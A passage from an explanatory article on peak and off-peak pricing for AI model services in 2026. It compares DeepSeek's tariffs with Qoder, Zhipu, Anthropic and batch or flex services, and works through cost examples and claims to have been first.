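| Flat rate until 16 August 2026 | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 1.45 yuan |
| June plan, peak hours (never charged) | 0.05 | 6 | 12 | 2.90 yuan |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.74 yuan |
| From 17 August, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 7.47 yuan |

Waiting for the off-peak rate saved 3.74 yuan, or about 55 cents at DeepSeek's dollar prices. An individual would hardly notice, but a company running 1,000 such jobs a day would save more than 3,700 yuan daily.

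Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) has a headline figure of "as much as 1,100%", which is the increase in the peak price of cached input, the cheapest item on the list. The whole job cost about five times as much as before at peak hours and 2.6 times as much off-peak. Cached input still matters a great deal for an agent, though. Its share of this job's cost rose from 17% to 40%.

On 10 September, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model than V4-Pro. TechNode (2026) gave its off-peak prices as 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for fresh input and 4 yuan for output, with rates doubling at peak hours. The same job would cost 0.80 yuan off-peak and 1.60 yuan at peak. A developer with an urgent job at 10:00 could save more by switching to V4.1 Flash than by waiting until noon to use V4-Pro, provided the cheaper model was good enough. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash beat V4-Pro on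 most coding and agent tasks but did worse on some knowledge tests.

DeepSeek also announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and bill them at the lower price. It reversed that decision before that date, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). In mid-October, V4-Pro was still on sale at its August prices, including the rate of 27 yuan.

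### Weekends and holidays

DeepSeek's August tariff at first had peak hours seven days a week. On Sunday 23 August, six days after the tariff took effect, DeepSeek made weekends off-peak from the start of that day, so developers paid weekend peak prices only on Saturday 22 August. The change cut peak hours from 49 a week to 35. Qoder, by comparison, charged its regular rates for 98 hours a week.

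DeepSeek told users they could now plan weekend work without worrying about peak prices, and said the change would help it balance computing capacity. This suggests its weekend demand was low enough to leave chips idle.

In September DeepSeek also exempted public holidays from peak pricing, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek调整API峰谷计费规则* (2026), a short item labelled as AI-generated. The exemption covered 25 to 27 September for the Mid-Autumn Festival and 1 to 7 October for National Day. It also covered Sunday 20 September and Saturday 10 October, when many Chinese offices opened to make up for the holiday. Demand was presumably higher on those two days than on an ordinary weekend, so DeepSeek seems to have preferred a simple rule to one that followed demand more closely.

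DeepSeek's peak hours closely follow the Chinese office day. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the peak periods as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. Prices drop for two hours at lunchtime, so a short agent job can run at the lower rate between noon and 14:00 China time. In New York in summer, the peak periods are 21:00 to midnight and 02:00 to 06:00, and the first of the week begins on Sunday evening. In London, the second peak period ends at 11:00 in summer and 10:00 in winter.

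By the tests in the previous section, DeepSeek's tariff looks much more like an attempt to spread load than Qoder's discount does. DeepSeek raised prices at the busiest hours, kept the peak periods short, and applied them to developers who buy directly by the token, some of whom have a lot of work they could move to other hours. DeepSeek (2026) also stated this purpose in its September notice, writing that peak and off-peak pricing "continues to balance demand".

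### Allowances that shrink at busy hours

A company that sells subscriptions can keep the monthly fee fixed and vary how much work the fee covers by time of day. Zhipu did this with its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for using its models in coding tools. In spring 2026, use of its newest models counted triple against a subscriber's allowance between 14:00 and 18:00 Beijing time, and double at other hours. The same work therefore used a third less of the allowance outside peak hours. For a time, a promotion lowered the off-peak multiplier from two to one, which increased the saving to two-thirds.

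For about two weeks in March 2026, Anthropic doubled Claude subscribers' five-hour usage allowance outside weekday peak hours (05:00 to 11:00 in San Francisco). Late that month, it made the five-hour allowance run out faster during those peak hours but left the weekly allowance unchanged. It advised people with large background jobs to run them at other times. In May, after securing more computing capacity, Anthropic lifted the peak-hour restriction for Claude Code, its coding agent.

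Anthropic rationed use during its peak hours, which were 20:00 to 02:00 Beijing time. These overlapped with the first four hours of what later became Qoder's off-peak discount window, presumably because so many of Anthropic's customers were in America and Europe.

A developer who calls DeepSeek's API at 10:00 pays more but gets the work done, while a subscriber who reaches a usage limit has to stop or wait. Subscribers do, however, know their monthly bill in advance. Qoder's scheme is closer to Zhipu's than to DeepSeek's, because Qoder also charged a fixed fee and changed only how fast subscribers used up their prepaid units. But Qoder's subscribers could buy more Credits if they ran out.

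### Batch and flexible services

AI companies commonly charge half price for batch processing, at any time of day, if the developer can wait for the results. OpenAI introduced its Batch API in April 2024. A developer uploads a file of requests and pays half the normal price, and OpenAI aims to return the answers within 24 hours. Google and Anthropic also sell half-price batch processing, and Alibaba Cloud offers it for some of the models on Model Studio.

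A batch service differs from a night rate mainly in who picks the time. DeepSeek publishes its discounted hours in advance, and the customer decides whether to wait for them. With a batch service, the provider runs the work whenever it has spare capacity, whether at night or during a daytime lull that no timetable could have predicted. If a new model causes a sudden rush, the provider can delay batch jobs, whereas DeepSeek has to serve everyone who sends requests at 18:00 for the lower price.

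Suppose a company wants to sort 10,000 customer reviews with V4-Pro at 10:00 on a Monday. Each review has 500 tokens of fresh input and needs 50 tokens of output. DeepSeek would charge 58.50 yuan to do it immediately, or 29.25 yuan if the company waited until noon. A batch service that charged half of DeepSeek's peak price would also cost 29.25 yuan, and the company could submit the work at 10:00, but the results might not arrive until Tuesday morning. DeepSeek's timetable is the better offer for this job because the cheaper hours start only two hours later.

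Batch processing works well for the reviews because they don't depend on each other, but it is too slow for an agent, whose steps have to run in order.

OpenAI's flex processing, introduced in April 2025, partly solves this problem. It costs the same as batch, but the program sends a request and waits for the reply as usual. Replies are slower, and OpenAI may refuse requests when it is short of capacity. An agent can work through a long job step by step at the lower price, as long as it can retry refused requests. Doubleword, which hosts other developers' models, offers a similar choice for V4-Pro. It recommends a slower service for the steps of long agent jobs and batch for large sets of tests, both at half its real-time price.

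A flexible service of this kind would have suited many QoderWork users in Beijing, who could have started a long report at 14:00 and had it by evening. But Alibaba's fixed hours were easy to explain to office workers, and users knew in advance which rate would apply.

The table compares the designs, with all hours in Beijing time.

| Service | What changes | Hours affected | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
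| DeepSeek, February to September 2025 | Price per token | 00:30–08:30 | 50% or 75% lower |
| DeepSeek, from 23 August 2026 | Price per token | Weekdays 09:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 | Double |
| Qoder, from June 2026 | Credits used | 22:00–08:00 | 50% to 80% fewer on the Qwen flagships |
| Zhipu's coding plan, spring 2026 | Allowance used | 14:00–18:00 | Three units instead of two |
| Claude subscriptions, late March to May 2026 | Five-hour allowance | 20:00–02:00 on American weekdays | Ran out faster |
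| Batch services | Speed of the answer | Any | Usually half price |

### Claims to be first

Zhipu's plan and Claude Code both treated busy and quiet hours differently in spring 2026, so Qoder was wrong, in any ordinary sense, to present time-of-day pricing as new to AI coding tools that July. Qoder could reply that Zhipu's plan supplied models for other companies' tools, and that Anthropic changed an allowance, not a price. The second point doesn't help much, because Qoder's own subscribers also paid the same monthly fee whenever they worked. DeepSeek's 2025 discount came before all of these, but it is weaker evidence against Qoder because it applied to direct access to a model, which developers could use for coding or anything else.

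DeepSeek had sold cheaper computing at night in China more than a year before Alibaba did, so Alibaba was first only with the name "Peak Valley Token". The Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报 reported on 18 July that Meoo and other Alibaba tools had taken the lead in China by launching Peak Valley Token at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which had opened the day before. But Meoo's night rate had started on 2 July, and QoderWork's on 23 June.

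Journalists made similar mistakes about DeepSeek. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) said the June plan was the first time the company had charged by time of day, but it had offered a night discount in 2025. The article also credited DeepSeek with a step no rival had dared to take, although Zhipu already counted afternoon use at a higher rate.

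In August, 证券时报 described DeepSeek's tariff as the first regular peak and off-peak pricing for commercial AI models in China. The claim may be true if "regular" excludes DeepSeek's earlier discount, which ended after six months, and subscriber-only schemes such as Zhipu's and Qoder's. DeepSeek would then be the first Chinese company to make time-of-day differences a lasting part of its per-token pricing.

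### A discount or a surcharge?

DeepSeek has described the same two-to-one price ratio as both a peak surcharge and an off-peak discount. In June it told developers that peak prices would be "2x the regular prices", and in August it advertised off-peak rates as "50% lower than peak".

An off-peak rate saves customers money only if it is lower than the price they paid before. APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models, warned its customers that DeepSeek's off-peak rate "is not a discount", because it was higher than the old price. Qoder's night rate for Qwen3.7-Max did lower the price for customers who were already paying, but by less than Qoder advertised.

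The choice also affects the provider's income. Suppose the invented provider from earlier, with 100 jobs by day and 40 at night, charges $35 for each. If nobody changes their habits, halving the night price loses it $700 a day, while doubling the day price gains it $3,500 a day. Either way, a customer who waits until night pays half as much. A company with more demand than its chips can handle can choose the surcharge and lose some customers, while one that is trying to win customers has good reason to offer the discount.

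Chinese developers complained mainly that the June plan's peak hours covered almost their whole working day. Some told Yicai that the timetable did more for users in Europe and America, who would mostly pay the lower rate. Qoder's discount could also be said to favor those users, but Chinese daytime users paid no more than the standard rate. DeepSeek answered that the pricing would make the service more stable, which would benefit people who worked at peak hours. It did not change the weekday hours, though the weekend exemption reduced the burden somewhat.

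Other developers accepted the surcharge. One long-time DeepSeek user told Yicai in June that DeepSeek would still be competitive at double the price, and that the quality of the finished model mattered more. At the time, the planned peak price for output was 12 yuan, not 27. 证券时报 defended peak pricing as fair, arguing that under a flat price, spare computing capacity in quiet hours subsidises the busy hours.

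Companies can withdraw off-peak discounts, and customers who scheduled their work around them may then have to reschedule it. Developers who had moved their work to the night in 2025 got about two weeks' notice that DeepSeek was ending its lower rate. The discounts also don't help customers who cannot work at night.

One developer told Yicai that both designs make costs harder to predict and add work for small development teams. Software that tracks spending has to account for the time as well as the number of tokens. LiteLLM's *Off-Peak Pricing*, the instructions for one such program, explains how to enter a provider's discount hours so that the recorded cost matches the bill. Its example uses 16:30 to 00:30 UTC, which was DeepSeek's discount window in 2025. Anyone who copied it in late 2026 would have recorded the wrong price for much of the day.

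APIYI, which resells DeepSeek's models, charges the peak rate all day. Its customers know what they will pay, but they have no reason to move work to the night, when DeepSeek itself charges less.

Yotta Labs runs V4-Pro on its own service and charges a flat $0.99 per million input tokens and $2.97 per million output tokens, exactly halfway between DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices. It has no separate rate for cached text. If it charges cached tokens as ordinary input, the 100-step agent job would cost about $10.30 there, compared with $1.10 from DeepSeek at peak hours and 55 cents off-peak.
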